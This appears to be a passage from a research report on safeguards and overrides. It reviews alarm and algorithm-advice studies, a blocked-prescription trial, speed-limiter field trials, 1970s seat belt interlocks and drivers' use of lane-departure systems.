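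In 2020 the committee that approves human gene names announced new names for the genes whose names Excel had been converting to dates, so that SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion, but left the conversion on by default. That default may well be right for most Excel users, since far more of them type dates than gene names. As with autocorrect and surnames, a rule that suits the majority repeatedly harms the same minority. However, a geneticist might publish the error without noticing it, while someone called Doyle usually sees when autocorrect has changed their name.

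### False alarms and missed events

An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). In principle, false alarms should make people slower to act when the alarm sounds, and misses should make them less willing to relax when it is quiet.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who kept a cursor on a moving target while monitoring a simulated system for faults with the help of an automated alarm. The alarm was prone to false alarms for some students and to misses for others. As expected, students whose alarm was prone to misses watched the system more closely while the alarm was silent. False alarms did more damage than the theory predicted. They changed students' behavior both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent, and they hurt overall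 performance more than misses did.

One possible reason people use an automated aid less after false alarms than after misses is that false alarms are more noticeable. Everyone nearby hears a buzzer that goes off for nothing, but a miss may go unnoticed. In *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing on Operator Use of an Automated Aid in a Target Detection Task*, Rice and McCarley (2011) made the two errors equally visible. Participants searched X-ray images of baggage with an automated aid that displayed its judgment as a text message on every trial, followed by a feedback message. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses did. The gap narrowed when the researchers worded false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments. This suggests that people mind a false alarm partly because it is a confident statement that turns out to be wrong.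 If so, software may lose less credibility when it wrongly displays "check this" than when it wrongly displays "this is dangerous".

Under the rule for heeding stops, someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of alarm should either answer every one or ignore every one. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants instead answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true.

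Answering alarms only as often as they tend to be true is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and that missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. A person who answers every alarm will be right 75% of the time, while a person who answers 75% of them at random will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The strategy might still be sensible outside the laboratory, where people can often look for other signs of danger and answer the alarms that seem most plausible.

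Imperfect alarms can still be better than none. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined results from 20 studies and estimated that automation helps people if it is right more than about 70% of the time, and that below that they would do better without it. The figure is an average across quite different tasks, and it measures the share of all cases the system judges correctly, not the share of its alarms that are true.

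### Advice from algorithms

Unlike an alarm, a forecast doesn't interrupt people, so research on forecasts shows how mistakes affect people who are free to ignore the software from the start.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make predictions, such as how well MBA students had done, based on their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. All of them then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's future predictions or to a human's. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat the human. They lost more confidence in the model than in a person who made the same mistake. Rejecting a better forecaster for this reason loses people money, so the study shows an error of judgment, not just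 a matter of taste.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and could choose between their own forecasts and a model's. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 73% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. About 70% used the model even when they could move its forecasts by only two points, compared with 47% when they could not change them. People who could make adjustments also made better forecasts, because more of them used the model.

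People seem to want some control, but not necessarily very much, which is encouraging for software that is meant to do what its user wants. A keyboard could offer a little control by keeping the typed letters on the suggestion strip, as *KeySense* (2026) proposes, so that one tap would reject a false correction. The keyboard in the online autocorrect study already showed the typed letters there, and participants still left 36% of its wrong corrections in place, so the option helps only people who notice a mistake and care enough to fix it. Although a two-point adjustment to a forecast does little harm, it is harder to let users adjust a safeguard that protects somebody else, because a small change to a blocked request might be all that a malicious user needs.

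Other experiments found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then revise their estimate after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought people had. Forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction gave similar results. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

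The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The people in the weight experiment had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, while the aversion in the 2015 study was strongest among people who had. The choices also differed, because people who move their answer part of the way towards advice still control it, as they do when they can adjust a forecast, but people who tie a bonus to a model give up that control.

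People's responses also depend on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with more than 82,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans when they thought it was more capable and did not think the task required attention to their individual circumstances. If either condition was not met, they tended to prefer a human. This suggests that people should accept a correction to "tge" much more readily than a correction to their own name, and a fraud check more readily than a judgment about why they asked a question. However, the studies mostly compare AI with a human alternative, and a phone's owner has no human proofreader to choose instead.

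### What short, low-stakes tasks leave out

Copying a phrase differs from writing a message because the participant has no reason to care about the words and no reader to be embarrassed in front of. Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues (2018), in *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour*, logged the messages that 12 people wrote on their own phones over 28 days, without autocorrect. The participants typed about 17.5 words a minute, compared with 33 in the online copying study, and a fifth of their keystrokes were backspaces. People who compose as they type may have more chance to notice a wrong correction than people copying a sentence quickly, so the 36% left unfixed in the copying study could be too high for everyday messages. Other laboratory studies probably understate how often people leave errors unfixed. All of the participants whom Kneifel and colleagues watched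 corrected their errors, possibly because an experimenter was in the room.

Short tasks are also weak evidence about habits. The online participants were paid $1 and finished in about nine minutes, which is too short to develop alert fatigue or get used to a keyboard's mistakes. Even the five-session study in *KeySense* covers only the early stage of learning, and it left out names and slang, which autocorrect handles worst.

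Alarm experiments have an additional problem because real emergencies are too rare to study in an afternoon. Researchers have to make faults common, so participants get far more practice at responding to true alarms than a nurse or pilot would. Participants also tend to be students with no other way to check whether the alarm is right.

Professionals may cope better with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined records of 495 alerts that warned American controllers of a possible collision between aircraft. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or reacted more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic for themselves, and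 much of the apparent alert fatigue in laboratory experiments may come from denying participants that kind of information.

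## Field trials of blocked prescriptions and limited driving speeds

In the 2000s, two groups of researchers tested safeguards on people during their ordinary work and driving. One group, in Philadelphia, blocked clinicians' orders for two drugs that are dangerous together. The other, in England, lent people cars that could not exceed the speed limit unless the driver overrode the limiter.

### A near-hard stop on two drugs

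Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In Penn Medicine's announcement of the Philadelphia results, Brian Strom, who led the research, called this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions known to matter. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing so.

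*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the team's trial of a stronger intervention. In August 2006, they randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, almost all of them doctors in training, to two groups. If clinicians in the first group ordered warfarin or a particular antibiotic for a patient already taking the other, they saw a message that the order could not go through and that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first, and those who thought the antibiotic was urgent had to phone the pharmacy.

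The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could override it on their own in one way. They could enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians did this for only seven alerts, possibly in part because the message that Strom and Schinnar quote does not mention the option.

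The control group saw no alert. A pharmacist phoned them, as before, and the researchers identified the orders that would have set off the alert. The trial therefore compared a computer's block with a pharmacist's phone call, and did not directly compare a block with a milder pop-up.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the first group and 20 of 148 would-be alerts (13.5%) in the control group.

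The team also reported an adjusted odds ratio of 0.12 for ordering the drug again, the undesired response. The raw figures give almost the same ratio. In the first group, 83 alerts led to a repeat order and 111 did not, so the odds were 83 ÷ 111, or 0.75. In the control group they were 128 ÷ 20, or 6.4, and 0.75 ÷ 6.4 is about 0.12. Strom and Schinnar describe this as clinicians being 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The share of alerts followed by a repeat order was about half as large in the first group (42.8%) as in the control group (86.5%).

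Halving the repeat orders is still a large effect, but the ten-minute measure is crude. If a pharmacist rang after half an hour and persuaded a doctor to cancel, that would presumably not count in the control group's favour. The measure may also have understated the block's benefit. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 repeat orders in the first group were for warfarin. Some of those clinicians may have stopped the antibiotic and then ordered warfarin again, which is roughly what the message told them to do.

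The result also depends on the behavior of only about 100 clinicians, 55 in the first group who triggered an alert and 45 in the control group who would have triggered one. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily less well, although the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the effect may have started to wear off. If so, the block became less effective within half a year, even though clinicians rarely saw it and the interaction it warned about was dangerous.

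### Four patients who waited

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was certain to work, so leaving the control group without it would be unethical. It then approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month. In February 2007, less than a month before the planned finish, the board ended the trial because the block itself might cause harm.

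The monthly checks had found four patients in the first group whose treatment was delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin late, by one day and three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board judged the risk serious enough to stop the trial.

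Strom says in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* that the clinicians probably got distracted partway through and never called the pharmacy. After the alert, a busy clinician had to take the next step, and if they forgot, the patient went without the drug. These cases also expose a flaw in how the trial measured success. The computer recorded a desired response if a doctor did not repeat the order within ten minutes, so it would have counted doctors who were interrupted and forgot about the order.

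The alerts in the first group involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay that the researchers blamed on the block. The researchers did not count bleeds in either group, so we don't know how many patients the block saved from bleeding. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. David Bates, a doctor who wrote an editorial about the trial, was more critical. He argued that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections, and that delaying it was more dangerous for those patients than the combination.

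The trial's designers had expected that some patients would urgently need the antibiotic and provided two ways to get past the block, but apparently these were not enough. Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops extremely sparingly. His example of a suitable case was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman, because almost no such patient would warrant an exception.

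### Asking for a reason instead

The same team ran a second trial at the same hospitals, this time with a soft stop for warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, another combination doctors are supposed to avoid. The University of Pennsylvania's registry entry for the trial, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, predicts that clinicians who had to pause and enter a "reason for override" would prescribe the pair significantly less often than clinicians who saw only a standard warning.

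The prediction was wrong. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, report that clinicians heeded 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the ordinary ones. The uncertainty is wide enough to allow for either a modest benefit or a doubling of the odds of an inappropriate order. But the trial ran for 16 months and recorded over 1,000 alerts, so it would probably have detected an effect close in size to the hard stop's.

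| | Warfarin and the antibiotic | Warfarin and anti-inflammatory drugs |
|---|---|---|
| What the test group met | A block, with a phone call as the main way past it | An alert that demanded a reason |
| What the control group met | A pharmacist's phone call, with no alert on screen | A standard warning message |
| Drug not reordered, test group | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Drug not reordered, control group | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |
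| Adjusted odds ratio for the unwanted order (95% interval) | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) |

The two trials do not establish that blocking a prescription works and asking for reasons does not, because the team did not randomly assign clinicians to a hard or a soft stop for the same pair of drugs. Clinicians may have worried less about the painkillers, and the two control groups received different warnings. The comparison is still better than most, because both trials recruited the same kinds of clinicians in the same hospitals over an overlapping period.

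Requiring clinicians to type a reason adds a few seconds to an order they have already decided on. The economic account of overrides predicts that such a short delay will change few decisions, and the result fits that prediction. Designers might still want the reasons for other purposes, such as finding out which alerts are useless, but this trial gives little basis for expecting that asking for a reason will by itself make clinicians reconsider.

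### Hard stops in other hospitals

In 2018 Powers and colleagues at Yale published a systematic review of 32 articles on hard stops in medical records systems. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 reviewed studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement. Individual hospitals reported fewer blood clots among trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for lower back pain.

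Only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. The hard stop worked better in three, including one in which it saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, reminders to renew orders for restraining patients worked equally well in either form. None of the four compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients, so there are few findings to compare with the Philadelphia team's most important one. Hospitals won't find delayed treatment unless they look for it, and hospitals may also be keener to publish their successes.

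The review defines a hard stop much as this report does, but some of the alerts it covers were required fields, which a clinician could get past by typing something in. In one study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that would trigger the block. In another, doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often did so in the fastest way available, even when this left contradictory notes in the patient's record. In a third, a hospital made doctors state the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, but they avoided the template and documentation did not increase.

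These workarounds can do more damage than an ordinary override, because a false entry may mislead the next doctor who reads it, while an override at least accurately records that the clinician disagreed.

Three of the ten studies that asked about users' experience found poor acceptance. Where staff accepted hard stops, the researchers mostly credited involving users in the design, revising it several times and responding quickly to complaints. In one study, they thought it helped that the alerts were rare. Nobody had tested these explanations, for example by giving only half of a hospital the version that users had helped to design. Many of the studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* described their methods too briefly to show which features of an alert mattered.

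### A limiter that drivers could override

Clinicians order drugs for their patients' benefit, but drivers who want to speed usually want to for their own sake, and speed limits protect other people as well as the driver. British researchers studied what happens when these drivers can override software that limits their speed with almost no effort.

*Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes 20 Skoda estate cars that the team converted to limit their speed, each with a digital map of local speed limits. When the driver pressed the accelerator to go faster than the limit, the car ignored the extra demand, and it could brake gently downhill. The driver could override the limiter by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when the car dropped below the limit, the car entered a zone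 with a different limit, or the driver pressed another button.

In this report's terms, this was a soft stop that drivers could override without giving a reason. It resembled a hard stop only in that the car stayed at roughly the legal speed if the driver did nothing.

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes four successive trials of cars fitted with a speed limiter, two around Leeds and two in Leicestershire. In each area, one trial used private motorists who had answered newspaper advertisements, and the other used employees of local organisations. Each person drove the car daily for six months, with the limiter off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. The report had complete data from 79 drivers, who covered 570,660 km while the car recorded their driving ten times a second.

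With the limiter on, drivers covered significantly less of their distance above the limit on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. The limiter made little difference on 60 mph roads, many of which are too winding for much speeding. It reduced the highest speeds far more than the average speed, and did not change the speeds of people already driving below the limit. Some speeding remained even when drivers did not override the limiter, because the system reacted with a lag and allowed some leeway for hills.

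The trials had no control group of drivers who never had the limiter. But in four trials that ran at different times, speeding fell when the limiter came on and rose again when it went off, and it is hard to think of anything other than the limiter that would produce that pattern.

### Who overrode it, and where

In a later analysis by Lai and Carsten, drivers overrode the limiter for 16% of the distance they travelled on 70 mph roads, 13% on 20 mph roads, and 7–8% on 30, 40 and 50 mph roads (cited in Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability*).

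These percentages make the limiter look more widely accepted than it was, because they include miles on which traffic, bends or the driver's own caution kept the car below the limit and there was nothing to override. For example, if a driver would have exceeded 70 mph on 40% of the distance and overrode the limiter on 16%, they overrode it on two-fifths of the distance where it would otherwise have slowed the car.

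Drivers overrode the limiter almost as much under 20 mph limits as on motorways. This is also more than one might expect, since 20 mph limits mostly protect people outside the car, such as children crossing the road. Drivers may have given strangers' safety too little weight, or they may have found 20 mph unreasonably slow. The logs do not show which explanation is correct.

Drivers whom a questionnaire before the trials had classed as intending to speed overrode the limiter more than those who did not intend to. Men overrode it more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones. Lai and colleagues described a general tendency for "those who need it most to use it least". Rowe and colleagues note that young and male drivers report more frequent road safety violations in general.

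People who intended to speed behaved much like everyone else on urban roads and differed only on 70 mph roads. Employees overrode the limiter less than private motorists in towns but more on fast roads. Carsten and colleagues suggest that employees were more conscious of the need to obey limits in town. Intention explained only about 11% of the variation in how much people sped, so a designer who used a questionnaire to identify likely overriders and gave only them a stricter limiter would misclassify many people.

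Designers may include an override for emergencies, such as overtaking with a car coming the other way, though the red button in the trials worked whatever the driver's reason for pressing it. Drivers did feel less safe with the limiter when overtaking or keeping up with fast traffic, but emergencies cannot explain why they overrode it for 16% of the distance on the fastest roads. Rowe and colleagues surveyed 121 drivers, few of whom had ever used a limiter, and found two groups of reasons for overriding it: keeping control of the car to avoid a crash, and getting there sooner or enjoying the speed.

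The volunteers were probably more open to a speed limiter than most drivers, and they knew the car was recording them. This suggests that drivers in general would override one more often.

### How drivers felt about it

Drivers rated the limiter when they received the car, after one and four months with it on, and at the end of the trial. Satisfaction dipped after the first month and then rose. Usefulness ratings followed a similar pattern, but those changes were not statistically significant.

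Drivers came to like the limiter more over four months, even though it intervened daily. Granulo and colleagues found that people judged public policies less harshly once they were in force, and the limiter trial suggests that this can extend to software, at least when users can override it. Drivers felt no less in control of whether they sped than before, and Lai and colleagues think the override may be why. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, in which people accepted a model much more readily if they could adjust its answers a little.

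However, satisfaction was highest in the final questionnaire, a month after the limiter was switched off. Drivers may have come to appreciate the limiter once it was gone, or may have found it easier to rate favourably when it no longer restricted them. Those who had intended to speed were significantly less satisfied than the others.

After driving with the limiter, people were less likely to believe that speeding would get them there sooner, presumably because their journeys had taken about as long as before, but more likely to believe that speeding would make them feel good. Reactance theory predicts that speeding should become more attractive when it is forbidden. The change in beliefs about journey time looks like ordinary learning, which was possible only because drivers had kept to the limit for a while.

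By the end of the trials, drivers said they intended to speed less than they had at the start, and they reported committing fewer violations. But the cars' logs showed that four months of driving within the limit had not created much of a habit. Lai and colleagues found no overall reduction in speeding between the first month and the last, although speeding fell in some of the four trials. Carsten and colleagues saw signs that drivers reached very high speeds on 70 mph roads less often than before, but this was an exception.

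Even so, 56% of participants approved of making everyone use a limiter, and 54% would have one in their own car if its use was voluntary. Some drivers may think speeding is worth giving up only if others do too.

### The price of a way through

In Philadelphia, the prescription block mostly worked, but it delayed treatment for a few patients who were exceptions. In the British trials, drivers could override the speed limiter, which they might need to do in an emergency, but this option appealed most to the people the limiter was meant to restrain. A designer who adds an override to prevent harm in exceptional cases therefore risks letting the people who most need the restriction avoid it.

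The earlier rule can be extended to show when a way through is worth having. As before, *p* is the share of stops that are right, *H* the harm that a right stop prevents, and *C* the cost of giving way to a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of wrongly stopped people who use the way through, and *b* the share of rightly stopped people who do. Adding it to an absolute block does more good than harm when

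(1 − *p*) × *a* × *C* > *p* × *b* × *H*

If everyone is equally likely to use the way through, *a* and *b* cancel out, leaving the condition under which the stop was not worth having. So for a worthwhile stop, a way through helps only if the people who need it are more likely to use it than the people who don't. Suppose that 90% of stops are right, and that wrongly blocking someone is twice as harmful as wrongly letting them through. The people who need the way through would then have to be more than four and a half times as likely to use it as everyone else.

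Making an override inconvenient is the obvious way to discourage people who don't need it, but it selects for determination rather than need. Penn Medicine describes the phone call in the drug trial as deliberately inconvenient. A distracted doctor gave up even though the patient needed the antibiotic, while a driver in a hurry might well make a phone call to be allowed to drive at 85 mph.

A designer could instead make a block easy to override for a specific exception and hard to override for anything else. The Philadelphia team did this for Pneumocystis pneumonia, and telling doctors about the option might have prevented some of the harm. This approach works only for exceptions that designers anticipate, and only if people answer honestly. Doctors generally have little reason to lie about a patient's infection, though the false entries in the Yale review show that some will if a form is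 tedious enough. A driver who had to declare an emergency before speeding would have a much stronger motive to lie.

The other possibility is to have somebody else judge each case. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals relied on a system in which ordering both drugs prompts a pharmacist to call the doctor. About 300 patients a year still receive both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. This is close to the arrangement that did so badly in the control group, but if the pharmacist forgets to call, the patient presumably gets both drugs, rather than going without one as happened when a doctor forgot to call under the hard stop.

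## Roadside and dealership counts of what drivers do

The drivers in the British speed-limiter trials had volunteered, and they knew that the car was recording them. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking into cars at traffic lights, or by checking a car's settings when its owner brings it in for a service. These counts cover ordinary owners who have had months or years to get used to a safeguard or find out how to disable it. Some researchers also telephoned the drivers they had observed to ask their reasons.

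### A car that would not start

In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear seat belts. From January 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, made carmakers install either automatic protection such as airbags or a light and buzzer that went off if the driver put the car in gear unbelted. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that nearly all carmakers chose the light and buzzer. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it.

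The agency then required an interlock on 1974 model cars, which went on sale in the second half of 1973. It used a simple logic circuit, not software, but it blocked drivers in the same way. The engine would not start until the driver had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt, so drivers could no longer defeat the system by keeping the belt permanently buckled.

NHTSA had done little testing. Cohen and Brown (1973), in *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, fitted rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four systems in turn and used counters in the boot to record engine starts and belt use. Drivers used the belt on 23% of trips with no warning system, 51% with a buzzer, 49% with a buzzer that they could not silence by leaving the belt permanently fastened, and 56% with an interlock. The last three figures did not differ significantly, and only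 94 of the drivers interviewed had used the interlock.

Even 56% is surprisingly low for a car that was not supposed to start without a belt. Either many renters had already found a workaround or the observers missed some belt use. In interviews, nearly a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car, though few people would bother to do so in a rental.

The early roadside results were much better than those of the rental test. Observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas found 59% of drivers wearing a belt in 1974 cars with interlocks, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. Among 1972 cars, the figures were 25% with a buzzer and 23% without, so the buzzer had made very little difference in privately owned cars. The gap between 1974 and 1973 cars was even larger for shoulder belts (48% against 7%), but the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece lap-and-shoulder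 belt, which probably explains some of the difference.

### Pulling the plug

Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, tracked belt use in 19 cities. Their observers at the kerb recorded who was wearing a belt, and used number plates to confirm each car's model year and telephone some of the owners. Over nine months in 1974, about 67% of drivers in interlock cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with about 28% in 1973 cars.

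Belt use fell steeply over the period the average covers. In February, 76% of drivers and front passengers in the 1974 cars, which had the interlock, wore some kind of belt, but by October only 51% did. Use in 1973 cars stayed between 24% and 28%, so a general change in attitudes to belts does not explain the decline. By June 1975, use in the 1974 cars had fallen to 43%.

Interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline. A third said someone had disconnected the interlock, usually by unplugging the sensor that detected a person in the seat. Another 13% used workarounds, such as buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it over the door handle, or starting the engine before sitting down. A further 23% wanted to disconnect the interlock but had not, mostly because they had not got around to it.

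About a quarter of the drivers who had disconnected the interlock or worked around it mentioned inconvenience, and similar numbers mentioned physical discomfort and short trips. Only about one in nine objected on principle. These answers fit an explanation based on drawbacks and benefits better than one based on reactance, although 22% expressed a general dislike that could include some reactance. People may also find it easier to complain about an uncomfortable strap than to admit that they resent being told what to do.

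Drivers who covered at least 20,000 miles a year were more exposed to crashes, yet they were more likely to have a disconnected interlock than those who drove under 10,000 (43% against 28%). Still, 52% of drivers who said they did not usually wear a belt in an older car reported wearing one in their 1974 car, so the interlock did work on some of the people it was meant for.

### Why Congress banned the requirement

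In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, attribute the ban to public resentment, including letters to Congress from drivers who felt the car was forcing them to buckle up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* adds that many people saw the interlock requirement as government overreach, and that carmakers had only about six months' notice to install the device.

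The interlock also stopped people who were doing nothing dangerous. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could prevent the car from starting, and an owner who wanted to warm up the engine in the driveway had to fasten the belt first. In the 1975 interviews, 9% of drivers said their car had failed to start even after they buckled up. Overall, 59% had an unfavourable impression of the interlock, as did 41% of those who usually wore both straps.

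Congress also banned NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Because carmakers changed their systems partway through the 1975 model year, Westefeld and Phillips could compare several versions. Some cars came with the interlock. Others had it disconnected but kept a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver buckled up. Later cars had only the brief reminder that the new law allowed.

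| System when the owner received the car | Drivers who said they wore a belt | Belt use observers saw in a smaller sample | Owners who reported disconnecting the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent light and buzzer | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 44% | 4% |
| None | 24% | 31% | – |

The persistent buzzer did better than the interlock, even though it could not stop anyone from driving. Disconnecting the interlock often disabled the reminder too, so by the time of the interviews 36% of the interlock cars had no working warning. Owners were less likely to disconnect the buzzer. The systems were not assigned at random, and interlock owners had owned their cars about a month longer on average, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain.

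When Congress banned the interlock, it also banned the reminder that seems to have worked better. A later test with rental cars in Phoenix found belt use of 13.1% with the eight-second reminder and 12.8% with none. The Transportation Research Board noted in 2004 that the eight-second reminder was still the federal standard.

The seat belt interlock did not create a lasting habit of wearing belts. Robertson found in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* that two-thirds of drivers in 1976 cars wore no belt. The results were similar in 1974 and 1975 cars, many of which were built with interlocks. National belt use had reached 75% by 2002, largely because states passed belt laws and police enforced them.

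### A less drastic interlock

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, later tested a milder version of the 1974 interlock. The driver could start the engine but could not shift into gear for 30 seconds unless the people in the front seats were wearing belts. Drivers could wait out the delay, so this version was closer to a soft stop than to the original interlock.

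The researchers recruited 32 people in Maryland who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a seat belt. Participants thought they were comparing versions of a Chevrolet and did not know anyone was monitoring their belt use. In the first week, all of them drove with a reminder that chimed for longer than usual. In the second week, half kept the reminder and half switched to a car with the gearshift interlock.

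Belt use rose from 85% to 89% of travel time in the interlock group and fell from 77% to 69% in the reminder group. The gap between the groups therefore grew by 12 percentage points, but two-thirds of that came from the decline among people who kept the reminder. With 16 people in each group, a few individuals could have produced much of the change. Six of the 16 interlock drivers at least once sat on the belt, waited for the block to lift or unbuckled during a trip.

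Another 16 participants said they always wore a belt, but the interlock initially blocked all of them because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling up. For these drivers it was a false alarm, though they could avoid it by buckling up first. About 80% of all participants found the gearshift interlock acceptable, while only 32% favoured one that stopped the engine from starting. However, they were borrowing the car for only a week, which may have made the interlock easier to tolerate.

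IIHS estimated that gearshift interlocks could save at least 718 American lives a year, and another 358 if drivers could not bypass them. The second figure seems optimistic given the experience with seat belt interlocks in 1974, because drivers have more reason to disconnect an interlock that is harder to bypass.

### Lane-departure systems left on

A lane-departure warning beeps or vibrates when a car drifts out of its lane without signalling. A related system, lane-departure prevention, also steers or brakes slightly to bring the car back. Many cars keep these systems on or off as the driver last set them, so researchers can record the owner's choice while the car is at a dealership for service.

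In 2015 IIHS researchers found lane-departure warning switched on in 87 of 265 Hondas (32.8%). Forward collision warning, which alerts drivers to an imminent crash ahead, was on in all but one. The following year the researchers checked 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that 51% had the lane-maintenance system on, compared with at least 90% for other crash-avoidance systems.

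The contrast with collision warnings suggests that drivers judge each system separately, which is what Lee and See meant by specific trust. Lane warnings can go off often when nobody is in danger, and drivers apparently switched them off without losing trust in the same car's collision warning.

By 2023, lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, up from the earlier 51%, according to Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*. Some of the increase reflects which cars they counted. Mazdas and Volvos made up 60% of the sample, and 99% of the Mazdas and 93% of the Volvos had the system on. The rate for the other four makes combined was about 73%, still well above 51%. Use of lane-departure prevention had also risen in Fords, Hondas and Volvos since 2016.

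Over the same period, many manufacturers replaced beeps with a vibrating steering wheel. In 2016, 54% of warning systems that vibrated were on, compared with 46% of those that used sound. In 2023, Hyundai (63%) and Kia (56%), whose cars still relied mainly on sound, had the lowest shares of systems turned on.

Manufacturers also added steering help, which was available in 44% of surveyed cars in 2016 and 99% in 2023. Drivers were more likely to leave it on than the warning beep, even though a steering correction is a stronger intervention. It may bother them less because the car deals with the problem itself instead of alerting them to it. Ford owners were an exception, with 42% keeping the warning on but turning off the steering help.

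### What a harder off switch hides

The third change was to the off switch. In 2016 nearly every lane system had a button that turned it off with one press, but by 2023 about half required the driver to go through a settings menu. Systems with a menu were on in 93% of cars, compared with 81% for systems with a button. After adjusting for make, age and other differences, Cox and colleagues estimated that a menu made a system 15% more likely to be on.

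In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox describes the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Making a system less annoying reduces the number of unhappy users, but making it harder to turn off may only stop some of them from switching it off. Either change could increase the number of systems left on, so a dealership count can't show how much each contributed.

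If 30% of drivers want to turn a system off and all of them can do so with a button, researchers will find it on in 70% of cars. If the setting is in a menu and half of those drivers fail to turn it off, researchers will find it on in 85%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Many drivers can want a system off and still leave it on. In the 1974 interviews, 23% of drivers wanted to disconnect the interlock but had not done so.

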